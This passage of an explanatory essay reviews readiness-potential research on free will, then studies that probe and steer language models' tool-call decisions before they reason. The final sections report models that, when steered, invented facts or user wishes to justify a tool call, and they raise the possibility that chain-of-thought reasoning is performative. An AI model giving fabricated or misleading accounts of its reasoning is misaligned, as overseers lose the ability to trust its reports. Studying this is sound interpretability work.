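To test the model, the team repeated Libet's task with 16 people, who each pressed a button 50 times. Two showed no readiness potential, so the EEG analysis used the other 14. The researchers chose the push, the leak and the threshold to match only how long people waited before pressing. They then aligned the simulated trials at the moment each crossed the threshold, averaged them and compared the curve with the real readiness potential from 3 seconds to 150 ms before the press. The curves matched closely (r² = 0.96), and nearby parameter values gave a worse fit. This is better evidence than a curve fitted directly to the readiness potential would have been, because the shape of the simulated curve was largely fixed in advance.

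The model does not explain all of the behaviour. In the model, each trial is independent of the last, but people who waited a long time on one trial tended to wait longer on the next. People also slightly preferred to press when the dot was in the lower half of the clock.

More realistic simulations can produce the same pattern. In *Spontaneous emergence of slow ramping prior to decision states*, Griffin, Schurger and Garagnani (2025) simulated six areas of the human frontal and temporal lobes, with circuits that formed through learning. Noise alone occasionally set off one of these circuits, and the researchers treated this as a spontaneous decision to act. The simulated waiting times were statistically indistinguishable from real people's, and the total activity reproduced the readiness potential. In single trials, activity also rose and fell without setting off a circuit.

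Activity starts to climb a second or more before the movement, and many people had concluded that the brain must have decided to move by then. These simulations undermine that inference, because the accumulator's average climbs in the same way although nothing is settled until the end. But they do not rule out early decisions, in Libet's task or anywhere else, since a brain that did decide early might produce the same average. The 2012 paper states that the study "does not prove that this possibility is in fact the case".

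The model is also about arbitrary choices. *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* compares deliberate and arbitrary choices, and uses the model to predict that there should be no readiness potential when people choose for reasons, because the value of the options should then drive the decision more than noise does.

 

*What Is the Readiness Potential?* (Schurger, Hu and colleagues, 2021) reviews work suggesting that the readiness potential may be more prominent before arbitrary choices than before reasoned ones.

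### Interrupting people with a click

If activity drifts throughout the wait, it should sometimes be near the threshold even when no movement is about to happen. To test this, Schurger and colleagues had their volunteers do another 150 trials in which a click could sound at a random moment. The volunteers had to press the button as fast as possible when they heard it. They should respond faster if activity is already near the threshold when the click sounds, so the slow negative voltage before the click should be larger on fast trials than on slow ones.

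The recordings from 13 people confirmed this. During the half second before the click, the voltage was significantly more negative before the fastest third of responses than before the slowest third. The volunteers could not anticipate the click, so the difference did not come from preparing to respond to it. They said "coincidence" if the click came just as they were about to press anyway, and the researchers excluded these trials, an average of 4%. Fast responses also came no later in the trial than slow ones, which counts against the idea that readiness simply grows as the trial goes on.

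Unconscious preparation is harder to rule out. The researchers argue that a click would coincide with it about as rarely as with conscious preparation. That holds if preparation normally ends in a movement. If the brain often starts to prepare and then stops without the person noticing, the clicks would give the same result. The researchers reply that this is essentially their own proposal, with "motor preparation" in place of "spontaneous fluctuations". On either description, activity can build up without a movement following.

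### Noise with a memory

In the 2012 model, the random input at each moment is independent of the last, a pattern called white noise. Real brain activity fluctuates more slowly, so its value at one moment resembles its value shortly before. Its power at frequency f falls roughly as 1/f^β, where β is zero for white noise and larger when slow fluctuations dominate. *Specific Relationship between the Shape of the Readiness Potential, Subjective Decision Time* (Schurger, 2018) used this kind of noise in the accumulator model. The best fit had β = 1.4, close to the 1.34 measured in the volunteers' EEG.

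He also considered that scalp electrodes might pick up the noise going into the accumulator instead of the accumulated level. When someone presses after a short wait, the input has usually been high and the level has climbed steeply, so the level is still low a second before it crosses the threshold. After a long wait, the level has usually crept up and is already fairly high a second before crossing. If the electrodes record the level, the early readiness potential should therefore be larger after long waits. It was smaller, as it should be if they record the input.

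Schurger also assumed that the brain has a second, slightly lower threshold that signals an imminent movement, and that people base their reports of W partly on when the level crosses it. A slow climb takes longer to get from the lower threshold to the upper one, so W should be earlier after long waits. The correlation between waiting time and W had the predicted sign in 13 of 14 people, but across all trials it was only −0.116, so waiting time accounted for little more than 1% of the variation in W.

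Both tests reused the 2012 recordings. *Probing for Intentions* (Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz, 2025) found no difference in the readiness potential between short and long waits, although its participants waited only about 4 seconds on average, compared with 7 in the original task. The 2012 paper matched the readiness potential to the accumulated level, and the 2018 paper matched it to the input. Both matches were good, but a smooth curve like this can come from several processes, so a good match is not enough to identify the right one.

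### How much work does the noise do?

*Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements* (Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes, 2023) makes this criticism in more detail. It argues that the evidence for the accumulator is indirect and that many summaries, including some by Schurger, misdescribe the model. Although Haynes led the scanner studies of left and right presses, the paper does not argue for a return to the old interpretation of the readiness potential.

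Nobody has measured the fluctuations that are supposed to trigger movements. They exist in the simulation, and the researchers compare only averages with the EEG. Searching single trials for small readiness potentials does not help much, because the background noise in EEG is about ten times as large as the signal. Schurger, Hu and colleagues describe an attempt to find similar events by using the average readiness potential as a template, but any such search will find some, because slow noise often takes that shape by chance. They concluded that recordings inside the brain would be needed to settle the question.

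Another criticism is that the constant push contributes more than most summaries suggest. Bogler and colleagues simulated 10,000 trials with the 2012 parameters and added up each input's contribution up to the crossing. On average, the push supplied 0.7 units and the noise supplied zero. The threshold is 0.298, so the leak must have drained the remaining 0.4. In many trials the noise held the level back overall and helped only at the very end. They compare the push to a strong person leaning on a stuck door, and the noise to a weak person whose rattling finally makes it open.

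Whether the push or the noise looks more important depends on the timescale. In a single millisecond the push adds 0.00011 units, while a typical random kick from the noise is almost 30 times larger. Over a whole second the push adds 0.11, while the kicks partly cancel and typically amount to about 0.1 in either direction. So the push is the larger reason why the volunteer moves at all within a reasonable time, but because it is the same in every trial, the noise explains all the differences in when she moves. The push fits the distal intention she formed when she agreed to press at some point, and even a large push is not evidence that she decided early when to press.

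The simulations also contradict the idea that the push first brings the activity near the threshold and the noise then carries it across. Without noise, the activity would reach about 90% of its final level after 5 seconds, but 52.7% of the simulated trials have crossed the threshold by then. In the 2018 version, the push alone is enough to cross the threshold. With I = 0.1 and k = 0.6, the activity would settle at 0.167 without noise, above the threshold of 0.1256, which it would cross after about 2.3 seconds.

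The most direct challenge comes from a rival model, the linear ballistic accumulator, in which the time of the movement is fixed at the start of each trial. Each trial draws a random starting level and a random slope, and the activity then rises in a straight line, without noise, until it reaches the threshold. Bogler and colleagues show that this model also fits the readiness potential well and predicts a similar distribution of waiting times. They add that it predicts faster responses to clicks when the activity has risen further. One result of the click experiment may not fit the model. A rising line should usually be nearer the threshold late in a trial, so fast responses should tend to come later, but they did not. The expected difference may be small, however, because the trials with the steepest lines end early and drop out.

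Both sides appeal to an experiment by Murakami and colleagues (2014), in which rats could wait for a large reward or give up and take a small one. Schurger cites it as support because some neurons fired at rates related to how long the rat would wait, like the input to an accumulator, while others ramped up to a fixed level just as it gave up. Bogler and colleagues reply that the predictive activity was brief and came mostly around the start of the trial, or even before it. That looks more like a bias set in advance, such as an expectation about when the large reward will come, than an input that builds up over time. They consider it still open whether the decision comes early or late.

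They also question what "random" means here. The noise term covers everything the model does not explain, and some of that could be an orderly process that nobody has identified. For example, a volunteer who wonders whether she has been spontaneous enough, or who keeps rough track of the time, could produce fluctuations that look random to the experimenter.

### Is the early signal preparation after all?

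Some evidence suggests that the build-up contains more than chance fluctuation. In *Precursor processes of human self-initiated action*, Khalighinejad, Schurger and colleagues (2018) had people wait for a target to appear on a screen. In some blocks they could skip the wait whenever they chose, and in others they skipped when told to. The EEG varied less across trials as either kind of skip approached, but the drop was larger before the self-chosen ones, as one would expect if a consistent process of preparation preceded them.

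An accumulator model can reproduce the fall in variability before a self-initiated action if its noise shrinks beforehand. Schurger, Hu and colleagues therefore argue that the finding doesn't undermine the view that the decision comes late, and that a change in the average or the variability before an event need not be intentional preparation for it. They are right, but the original model has constant noise and doesn't explain why it would shrink. The decision can still come late if the noise shrinks simply because time is passing, but if something reduces it because a movement is on the way, part of the process begins before the accumulator reaches its threshold.

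*Mesoscale cortex-wide neural dynamics predict self-initiated actions in mice* describes recordings from across the cortex while mice pulled a lever for water whenever they liked. The researchers could predict pulls 3 to 5 seconds ahead, and sometimes earlier. In the 2012 accumulator model, levels 5 seconds apart have a correlation of only 0.08, so its fluctuations would help little in predicting a pull that far ahead. Slower noise or growing thirst could still make pulls predictable that early without a decision. The mice were also more likely to start moving in certain phases of their ongoing activity, as the fluctuation accounts would predict.

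*The performance of mind* (2026) accepts the accumulator but interprets the build-up as guided preparation. Like Brass, Furstenberg and Mele's paper, it traces each movement back to the volunteers' conscious agreement to take part. On this view, that decision gradually recruits neurons until their activity reaches the threshold, and only awareness of the exact moment comes late. The build-up is therefore purposeful but is not an unconscious decision. This account does not explain why the movement comes at one second rather than the next, which the noise was meant to explain.

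### Slow cortical potentials

A related account explains the buildup without an accumulator. The voltage of the cortex drifts slowly between more negative and positive phases, and the motor system seems to be somewhat more excitable during the negative ones. People would then start spontaneous movements more often in negative phases, so averaging recordings aligned to those movements would give a negative voltage. According to Schurger, Hu and colleagues, the neuroscientists who proposed this idea call it the selective slow-cortical-potential sampling hypothesis. Like the accumulator account, it attributes the readiness potential to biased sampling, but here the slow drift only makes a movement more or less likely.

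*Stoicism, mindfulness, and the brain* reports that the voltage shifts negative before about two-thirds of button presses and positive before the other third. If the shifts were all the same size, their average would be a negative shift one-third as large. No single trial would look like that average, and a third of the movements would happen without anything like a readiness potential.

These proportions do not prove the hypothesis, because EEG is noisy. If an identical negative shift came before every movement, and the background noise had a standard deviation 2.3 times as large as the shift, the noise would reverse the sign in about a third of the trials and give the same two-to-one split. A better test is to compare stretches of EEG before movements with matched stretches that no movement followed, as a 2026 study did. Researchers face the same selection problem with language models when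 they line up reasoning traces on the point where an answer appears.

### What people report when they say they were preparing

If the early build-up were preparation that a person could notice, people interrupted during it should say they were getting ready to move. Some earlier experiments found that they did. *Probing for Intentions* tested this with 24 people, 20 of whom showed a readiness potential. They pressed a key whenever they liked after about 3 seconds, but had to hold still if they heard a tone. They then said whether they had been preparing to move when the tone sounded.

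The EEG before the tone was no more negative when people answered yes than when they answered no. The data were about 11 times more likely if there was no difference than if there was one. A build-up appeared before tones that came too late for people to stop themselves from pressing. When Gavenas and colleagues counted these trials as preparation too, they got a build-up like the one in the earlier experiments. Those experiments may therefore have mixed early preparation with movements that were already under way.

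The team then simulated several explanations. In the classic explanation, an unconscious decision starts a steady rise in activity, and people report preparing if the tone comes after that decision. This predicts a larger build-up before yes answers, which the recordings did not show. A model in which people report based on an accumulator's level at the tone makes the same wrong prediction, because that level is close to the level just before. The model that best matched the recordings used a noisy accumulator, with reports based on whether its activity rose in the 200 ms after the tone. The noise after the tone is independent of the noise before it, so the answers would be almost unrelated to the earlier build-up. A ballistic accumulator fails because its slope is the same before and after the tone.

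On this explanation, the question prompts people to check a fluctuating signal, so a yes answer need not mean that they already had an intention when the tone sounded. But the researchers tuned some of the models by hand and tried only two rules for how people arrive at an answer. The recordings also showed that when people said they had been preparing, rhythmic activity in the beta range (roughly 12 to 30 cycles per second) had weakened before the tone over the motor cortex opposite the hand they would have used. This weakening normally comes before voluntary movements, so people may have had some access to real preparation that the readiness potential did not reveal.

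## When is a person committed to moving?

Even if a slow rise in brain activity comes before nearly every movement, how well it predicts movement depends on how often it also occurs when no movement follows. Suppose a researcher cuts a long recording into stretches of equal length, and one stretch in ten ends in a button press. The rise appears in 90% of the stretches that end in a press and in 30% of the others. Out of 100 stretches, 9 have a rise and a press, and 27 have a rise but no press, so only a quarter of the rises are followed by a press. Someone who averaged only the stretches with a press would see a clear build-up but miss the 27 rises that weren't followed by one.

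Libet and most of his successors analyzed only recordings that ended in a movement. To learn how well the readiness potential predicts a movement, researchers also need recordings in which no movement follows.

### A slideshow that sometimes advanced by itself

In *The time course of neural activity predictive of self-initiated movement* (2026), Jeay-Bizot, Schurger and colleagues compared EEG recorded before button presses with EEG recorded before automatic slide changes. Fifteen people in California watched a slideshow of nature photographs. Before each photograph, the word "manual" or "automatic" appeared for a second. On manual trials, people pressed a button to move on whenever they liked, after looking for at least about 3 seconds without counting. On automatic trials, the slide changed by itself after a delay drawn at random from that person's own viewing times on manual trials. Both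 kinds of trial therefore lasted about equally long on average and ended with a new slide that the person was waiting for, but only the manual ones ended in a movement.

A decoder then classified each trial as manual or automatic from half a second of EEG. It combined 200 simple rules, each checking whether one feature of the signal was above or below a threshold. When adding each new rule, training gave more weight to the trials that earlier rules had misclassified. The researchers had chosen this method using recordings from three other people. They trained and tested the decoder separately at 20 ms steps through the trial, using 350 to 1,400 trials per person.

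They labelled each score with the time its half-second window ended, so the score for any moment used only EEG from before that moment. In Scientific American's *Neuroscientists Should Set a High Bar for Evidence against Free Will*, Schurger, Adina Roskies and Uri Maoz warn that careless windowing can give a decoder data from the period it is supposed to predict. Some digital filters have a similar effect because they spread later activity into earlier parts of the signal.

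Researchers have no agreed method for finding when a slow ramp begins, so the team used three. The first puts the onset at the last moment the curve crossed its baseline. The second puts it at the point, counting back from the press, where 90% of the area between the curve and the baseline has been covered. The third uses t-tests and puts it at the first of three consecutive moments that differ significantly from the baseline. The team applied all three to the average EEG over the motor cortex on manual trials and to the decoder's AUC.

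| Method | Ramp in the average EEG begins | Above-chance decoding begins |
|---|---|---|
| Last crossing of the baseline | 1.13 s before the press | 0.44 s before the press |
| 90% of the area | 0.77 s before the press | 0.34 s before the press |
| t-test | 0.53 s before the press | 0.10 s before the press |

Whichever method is used, decoding starts 0.4 to 0.7 seconds later than the ramp. These averages make decoding look earlier than it typically was, because a few participants had very early starts. Without the three most extreme participants, decoding started only 20 ms before the press by the t-test method. For the typical participant, the AUC rose clearly above 0.5 and stayed there only from about 20 ms after the press.

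The AUC reached 0.87 just after the press. The finger was already moving by then, so this score reflects the movement itself, but it shows that the decoder worked. The team also tested the ramp directly by fitting a straight line to each half second of EEG at each of 23 electrodes and giving a second decoder only the slopes. This decoder did about as well as the main one before the press, so the ramp itself offered hardly any early warning.

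One reason is that automatic trials had a ramp too. By the baseline-crossing method, it began 1.01 seconds before the slide changed, almost as early as on manual trials. Brain activity often shifts slowly while people wait for something they expect to see, so part of the ramp before a press probably came from anticipating the next photograph.

### How an earlier baseline misleads a decoder

Many earlier studies, including Fried's recordings of single neurons, trained a decoder to distinguish activity just before a movement from activity earlier in the same trial. When the team analysed the slideshow recordings this way, using a window that began 3 seconds before the press as the example of "no movement", decoding seemed to start about one second sooner on one measure and almost two seconds sooner on another.

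They then ran both analyses on simulated data with no real effect to find. One set came from the accumulator model and the other was pink noise, in which slow fluctuations are stronger than fast ones. The researchers randomly labelled half of the simulated trials manual and half automatic, and the decoder could not distinguish the two. But when it compared later windows with an early one, its AUC rose well above chance in both sets, much as it had with real EEG.

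In the accumulator data, some of this comes from lining up every trial on the moment it crossed the threshold. The pink noise had no threshold to cross. Its values are simply more alike when they are close together in time. For the noise in the accumulator model, once it has settled, the difference between two values t seconds apart has a variance of

2v(1 − e^(−kt))

where v is the variance of the signal and k is the leak. With k = 0.5, this comes to 0.44v after half a second and 1.55v after 3 seconds. EEG researchers usually subtract a baseline taken from early in each trial. The values soon after that baseline then stay near zero, while later ones scatter more widely. A flexible decoder can use the difference in scatter to tell late from early, even if nothing is about to happen.

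A related objection applies to the mouse recordings in *Mesoscale cortex-wide neural dynamics predict self-initiated actions in mice*, because the comparison data came from the same trials as the lever pulls. It also applies to Soon's prediction of when people would press, but not to his prediction of left or right, because that decoder compared two kinds of press at the same point in the trial. A study of which action someone will choose can use the other action as its control, but a study of whether or when they will act needs periods in which they do nothing.

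### What a failed prediction can establish

A decoder can fail because the information is absent or too faint to detect. The researchers had several reasons for thinking their method was sensitive enough. It performed very well just after the press, and it easily picked up slow changes when it compared different times in the same trial. A neural network designed for EEG gave similar results. Magnetic recordings, which locate activity more precisely, also gave similar results in the three people used to choose the method.

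eLife published the paper as a reviewed preprint with comments from two reviewers. The first praised the control condition and the criticism of earlier methods but doubted the main conclusion. A method that detects a large signal at the time of the press may still miss a small signal half a second earlier. The reviewer pointed out that the average AUC was already slightly above 0.5 before the last 100 ms, and that the average EEG on the two kinds of trial visibly separated about 500 ms before the press. With 15 participants, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that no difference existed. The reviewer also questioned how the team had processed the recordings, since extra electrical noise could have hidden a faint signal.

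It also criticizes the half-second window. The score for 100 ms before the press uses EEG from 600 to 100 ms before it, so the useful information might have come from the early part of that window. But windows that ended slightly earlier contained most of the same EEG and did barely better than chance. The earlier activity was therefore not enough by itself, but it may have helped in combination with later activity, and testing narrower windows would show whether it did.

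For a few participants, decoding began about as early as the ramp in their average EEG. The team replies that it claimed only that an early ramp does not guarantee early decoding, not that early decoding was impossible. Early decoding could also reflect an inclination rather than a decision.

Manual trials also differed from automatic ones in that people expected to move and to feel the button. This should have made the two kinds of trial easier to tell apart, so it cannot explain why the decoder failed. The decoder could tell them apart while the instruction was on the screen, with individual AUCs peaking at about 0.65, but then mostly lost the difference until shortly before the press. People must still have known which kind of trial they were in, or they would not have pressed at the right times. So for several seconds their brains differed in a way that the decoder could not find. It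 could have missed an early decision in the same way, and the team accepts that one might be detectable in individual neurons. The result is strong evidence against treating the readiness potential as a sign of early commitment, but much weaker evidence against early commitment itself.

The second reviewer said the study strongly confirmed what earlier work had suggested less clearly, but objected that only one of the two conditions contained a movement, so the results concern movements and not intentions to move. A small extra experiment comes closer to separating the two. Three more people watched for an urge to move, as in Libet's experiment. On manual trials they acted on the urge, and on automatic trials they let each urge pass and waited for the next. The results looked similar, but with only three people they are only weak evidence.

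### A duel with a computer

To find out when it becomes too late to stop a movement, someone has to try to stop it; predicting the movement shortly before it happens does not show this. Schultze-Kraft (2016), in *Brain-Computer Interfaces for Cognitive Neuroscience and Advanced Mental State Assessment*, describes a game that tested it. A person sat with one foot in front of a pedal and watched a light. Once the light had been green for 2 seconds, she could press the pedal whenever she liked and win a point. If the light turned red, she had to stay still, and she lost a point if she pressed anyway. Electrodes on her calf recorded when the muscle became active.

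In the first stage, the light turned red at random moments. The researchers used EEG from this stage to train a decoder to recognise the readiness potential. In the second stage, the decoder ran continuously and turned the light red when it detected one. Before the third stage, the researchers told people that a computer was predicting their movements and asked them to move unpredictably. Twelve people took part, but two had such small readiness potentials that the decoder performed near chance, so they did not continue.

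*The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface* (Blankertz, Acqualagna and colleagues, 2016) summarises the results. People pressed without being interrupted by a red light in about two-thirds of trials when the lights were random, and in about a third when the decoder controlled them. Trying to be unpredictable made little difference. An earlier conference abstract, *A Man vs. Machine Shootout Duel* (Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues, 2015), concluded that people have very limited control over the brain signals that reveal their upcoming movements.

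They had more control over whether to move. When people started to move despite a red light, the light had almost never come on more than about 200 ms before the first muscle activity. The decoder also made earlier predictions. On 40% of the trials in the last two stages, the researchers left the light green and only recorded when the decoder detected a readiness potential, and many of these silent predictions came more than 200 ms before the movement. So people usually stayed still when an early prediction turned the light red.

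Some of the trials without movement may have been false alarms, in which the person had not been about to press. So the researchers looked for another sign of preparation, a weakening of certain EEG rhythms that probably has a different source from the readiness potential. They found it before the red lights the decoder triggered, but not before the random ones in the first stage. At least some people had probably started to prepare and then stopped.

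When the light turned red less than 200 ms before muscle activity began, people could no longer keep the foot still, but they could sometimes stop it before it pressed the pedal. In most of the completed presses, the light turned red only after the muscle was active. The point after which people can't stop is therefore later for pressing the pedal than for starting to move the foot.

The 200 ms figure also includes the time it takes to see the light and respond to it. Psychologists often describe stopping as a race between a process that leads to the movement and a second process, triggered by the stop signal, that would prevent it. If the second process takes most of the 200 ms, the brain may still be able to halt the movement until much closer to its start. The figure is best read as the latest time a red light can appear and still prevent the movement.

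Matsuhashi and Hallett found a somewhat different limit, about 130 ms before the action, in an experiment cited in the 2019 paper *Probing for Intentions*. Their stop signals were sounds, which people react to a little faster than lights, and this may account for part of the difference. Blankertz and his co-authors add that the limit probably varies from trial to trial and that it may be impossible to tell on a single trial whether it has passed.

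Earlier work only correlated brain activity with movement, and nobody can tell from a finished recording whether the movement could still have been stopped. In the game, the researchers intervened by turning the light red soon after the readiness potential began, and found that people could often still stop. This result supports Libet's suggestion that people can veto a movement at a late stage.

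But people can cancel an action they have already decided on. A driver who has decided to pull out will still brake if she sees a cyclist, even though she would have pulled out otherwise. Similarly, a player who stops when the light turns red 300 ms before she would have moved may have already decided to press, or may only have been close to deciding. So the game shows when a movement can no longer be stopped, but a player may be committed to it well before then.

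### Choosing a charity

In all these experiments, people had no particular reason to move at one moment instead of another. *Neural precursors of decisions that matter* (2019), by Maoz and three colleagues, tested whether the readiness potential also precedes choices with consequences. Eighteen people rated a list of charities and then saw them in pairs. In some blocks, they pressed a left or right key to choose which charity they wanted to receive $1,000. In others, each charity would get $500 whichever key they pressed. People kept their hands on the keys throughout and responded as soon as they had decided.

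Participants took the consequential choices seriously. They spent 2.33 seconds on average on these, compared with 0.99 seconds on the arbitrary ones, and took longer when they had rated the two charities similarly. The consequential choices matched their earlier ratings 91% of the time, while the arbitrary choices matched them 52% of the time, which is close to chance.

A clear readiness potential preceded the arbitrary choices, but before the consequential ones the voltage was not significantly different from zero. Over the last second, the voltage fell almost seven times as steeply before arbitrary choices as before consequential ones. Fourteen people showed a significant downward slope before arbitrary choices, but only five before consequential ones.

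Maoz and his colleagues checked whether the difference in response times could explain this. For each person, they compared the faster half of the consequential choices with the slower half of the arbitrary ones, which brought the averages to 1.63 and 1.40 seconds. The pattern stayed the same, as it did when they changed the baseline or the filtering of the EEG.

It is less certain that the readiness potential was completely absent before the consequential choices. With the original baseline, the evidence did not clearly favour its absence or its presence. With a baseline from just before the movement, the data were about three times more likely if there was no readiness potential than if there was one. That is moderate evidence from a small group, and a much weaker readiness potential remains possible. Even so, the readiness potential cannot be a general marker of deciding to act, because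 it almost disappears when a choice has consequences.

The readiness potential cannot simply be a marker of preparing to act, because it differed between arbitrary and consequential choices even though people pressed the same keys for both. The researchers also measured the lateralised readiness potential, a later difference in activity between the two sides of the brain that reflects preparation of a particular hand. This was similar for both kinds of choice, so the last stage of preparing the movement seems to have been similar too.

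To explain this, the researchers extended the accumulator model. In their model, each option has its own accumulator, and the first to reach the threshold determines the choice. For arbitrary choices, the accumulators are in the supplementary motor area, beneath the electrode that records the readiness potential, and noise largely determines which one reaches the threshold first. For consequential choices, they are in some other region, and the outcome depends on how much the person values each charity. Activity in the supplementary motor area then drifts without a threshold, so it can be at any level when the person presses, and averaging over many presses gives only a slight slope.

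The researchers fitted this model to the response times and choices, and the EEG it predicted resembled the recordings. But some of that agreement comes from how they built the model, because they removed the threshold from the supplementary motor area for exactly the choices that lacked a readiness potential. The model shows that the accumulator account is compatible with the result, but it doesn't establish that the two kinds of choice take place in different regions.

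The study matters most to the debate about free will, where it supports the objection that results about arbitrary movements may not extend to choices made for reasons. Extending them would require showing that the same brain signal precedes both. The study does not show that consequential choices are more conscious. The researchers expect that other brain activity precedes these choices, and they did not ask people when they had decided. The task also differs from Libet's in that people responded to a pair of names instead of waiting for an urge, so it is a better guide to how people choose between options than to how they choose when to act.

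### Predictable is not the same as settled

Recent recordings from inside the brain may revive the idea that actions are settled early. According to *A brain-wide, trial- and time-dependent deterministic drive for self-initiated action decisions*, the activity of neurons in eight areas of the mouse brain predicts, up to several seconds in advance, when a mouse will act. In the study's model, this activity rises faster and faster before the action, with a starting level and rate that vary from trial to trial. Noise affects the timing, but the rise would trigger the action even without noise.

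This is stronger evidence for early predictability than anything from scalp recordings, which may miss such activity. It would also make early commitment more plausible, because if the rise reliably ends in an action when nothing interferes, the action is in a sense already settled while the mouse is still waiting. But it could still be possible to stop the action. Once someone switches on a kettle, we can predict fairly accurately when it will boil, yet anyone can switch it off before then. Similarly, we can't learn how late an action could still be stopped just by predicting when it will happen.

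Preparing to move is different from deciding to move, because the brain can get a hand ready before the choice is complete and then cancel the preparation. The EEG study *Tracing the neural trajectories of evidence accumulation and motor preparation processes* tried to track the two separately during voluntary choices. One signal, over the centre and back of the head, seemed to track the developing decision. Weakening rhythms over the motor cortex tracked how ready a particular hand was to move. The readiness potential over the left side of the brain looked more like a late step in preparing the hand than like the decision. Researchers who record only one of these signals could easily mistake readiness for a decision.

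To test whether a signal predicts an action, researchers need matched stretches of neural activity that no action follows, as in the slideshow. To test for preparation, they can check whether the person is readier to make one specific movement, for instance by looking for activity that favours one hand or by measuring how fast she responds to an unexpected cue. To test for commitment, they need to run the decoder forwards in time, without information about when or whether the action will come. If the signal marks commitment, the action should follow almost every time the decoder detects it and the researchers don't intervene. Schurger, Roskies and Maoz argue that anything short of near-perfect accuracy may be ambiguous. To find the point of no return, researchers then need to give stop signals at many different moments.

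Whether a person can still change her mind matters for machines that act on predictions of her movements. In a driving simulator, researchers used EEG, muscle activity and pedal movements to detect that a driver was about to brake in an emergency. They estimated that a car could brake about 130 ms sooner this way, which at 100 km/h would shorten the stopping distance by 3.66 metres. Blankertz and colleagues advise against letting such a system trigger critical actions, because the driver would lose her last chance to change her mind and, for example, steer around the obstacle instead.

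## What can be decoded from a language model before it acts?

In 2023, Koyena Pal and colleagues showed in *Future Lens* that a language model's activations at a single token can contain enough information to predict several later tokens. Pochinkov and colleagues later decoded whole paragraphs. They counted any decodable information about an upcoming paragraph as planning, without addressing whether a model plans the way a person does.

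The researchers worked mainly with a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, and recorded its activations at the blank line between two paragraphs. One decoder, which needed no training, copied these activations into another run of the same model, whose prompt was only a blank line, and that run then wrote a paragraph. The other decoder was a linear map from the activations to a numerical summary of the next paragraph. A separate program turned that summary back into text. For comparison, the researchers had the blank-prompt run continue from the first few tokens of the real paragraph.

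Both decoders did about as well as giving the model the first five tokens. On a measure of similarity in meaning to the original paragraph, text written without clues scored 0.20, and text written with the full context scored 0.82. The linear decoder scored 0.55, the copied activations 0.43 and the five-token clue 0.50. The linear decoder's text was at least in a related field 76% of the time, compared with 4% for text written without clues. But only 3% of its paragraphs shared moderately specific details with the original, compared with 15% for the copied activations. The activations therefore reveal the topic of the next paragraph much better than its details.

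Decoding further ahead was harder. Outlines of the whole text decoded from the end of the prompt got the subject at least roughly right in 61% of cases, but matched few details. Pochinkov and colleagues also used a larger model, Gemma 2 9B, to find out when the information appears. The similarity between the decoded text and the coming paragraph was only 0.12 shortly before the paragraph break, but rose to 0.48 at the break. They conclude that these models keep recognisable plans, but mostly for the next section only, and form them just before writing it.

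### Will the model call a tool?

Developers of agents usually care more about what a model will do than what it will write about. *Therefore I am. I Think* studies one simple action, calling a tool, in Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B. Both are reasoning models, meaning they are trained to write a chain of thought before answering.

The main benchmark, When2Call, gives the model a request and a list of tools, which may be empty. Calling a tool is the right response in about 57% of cases. In the others, the model should answer directly, ask for missing information or say that it cannot help. A second benchmark, built from a collection called BFCL, mixes requests that a listed tool can handle with requests that none of them can. The probes had to predict whether the model would call a tool, regardless of whether it should.

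The researchers let each model finish its response and then trained linear probes on the recorded activations. They trained one probe for roughly every fourth layer at each of nine positions, from the pre-generation state to the first token after the reasoning. In the pre-generation state, the best probes had an AUC above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four model-benchmark combinations. About 5% of the way into the reasoning, the AUC dropped, but it was close to 1 again by the end. The researchers suggest that the models introduce uncertainty as they start to check the options.

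The prediction from the model's state before it generated any text agreed with the prediction from the end of its reasoning in more than 80% of cases, and the later prediction matched the actual decision almost perfectly. In the remaining cases, either the reasoning changed the outcome or the early prediction was wrong. The researchers conclude that a model can encode its choice of action before it starts reasoning in text, and they ask whether some of the reasoning is performative.

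The paper does not compare its probes with a classifier given only the prompt. Such a classifier might also do well, since a model is very unlikely to call a tool when the prompt provides none.

Two other papers report related signals. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) trained probes to predict tool calls on arithmetic and general-knowledge questions. The probes reached a Matthews correlation of at least 0.4 across most layers and positions of nearly every model, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. If both outcomes are equally common, and so are both kinds of error, 0.4 corresponds to 70% accuracy. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026), the probe predicts whether the model needs a tool to solve the task. Because models don't always call a tool exactly when they need one, the method then begins the model's response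 with a statement that it will use a tool or can manage without one.

### Reversing the decision

*Therefore I am. I Think* also tests whether changing the activations changes the decision. The researchers averaged the pre-generation activations from cases in which the model called a tool, and subtracted the average from cases in which it did not. They then added the difference, v, to the model's activations h at one layer:

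h′ = h + αv

A positive α pushes the model towards a tool call and a negative α pushes it away. The researchers applied the push while the model processed the prompt and while it wrote. They tested each direction on 100 held-out cases in which the model had originally done the opposite. The table gives the share of decisions that the strongest push reversed.

| Model and benchmark | Prevented a call | Caused a call |
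|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The abstract gives the overall range as 7% to 79%. A push of similar size in a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task reversed no decisions, so the effect depends on the direction of the push. Qwen3-4B was harder to steer with its reasoning switched off, and the strongest push reversed at most 29% of its decisions. Reasoning makes the text longer, which may give a push applied to every token more opportunities to affect the decision.

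When steering changed the decision, the model often wrote a justification for the new one. For example, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool available set the volume. Without steering, the model wrote that it could not play music, but with steering, it wrote that the user might want the volume tool, then set the volume to 100. Two other language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, sorted the responses into six categories. They agreed on the category for 58 of the cases in which steering made Qwen3-4B call a tool on When2Call. In 53 of these, they judged that Qwen3-4B had invented facts, default values or wishes of the user to support the call.

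Preventing a call more often led to long, hesitant reasoning. When a user wanted a unisex hair salon in Pleasanton, the unsteered model searched for one immediately. The steered model wrote almost three times as much, including concerns that the user had not named a state, and ended with a request for more information.

The researchers take this as a warning that a chain of thought may mislead readers about why a model acted. Their examples show that a model can write a justification for a decision that someone has imposed on it, but not how often its ordinary reasoning works this way.

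### Which tool will it be?

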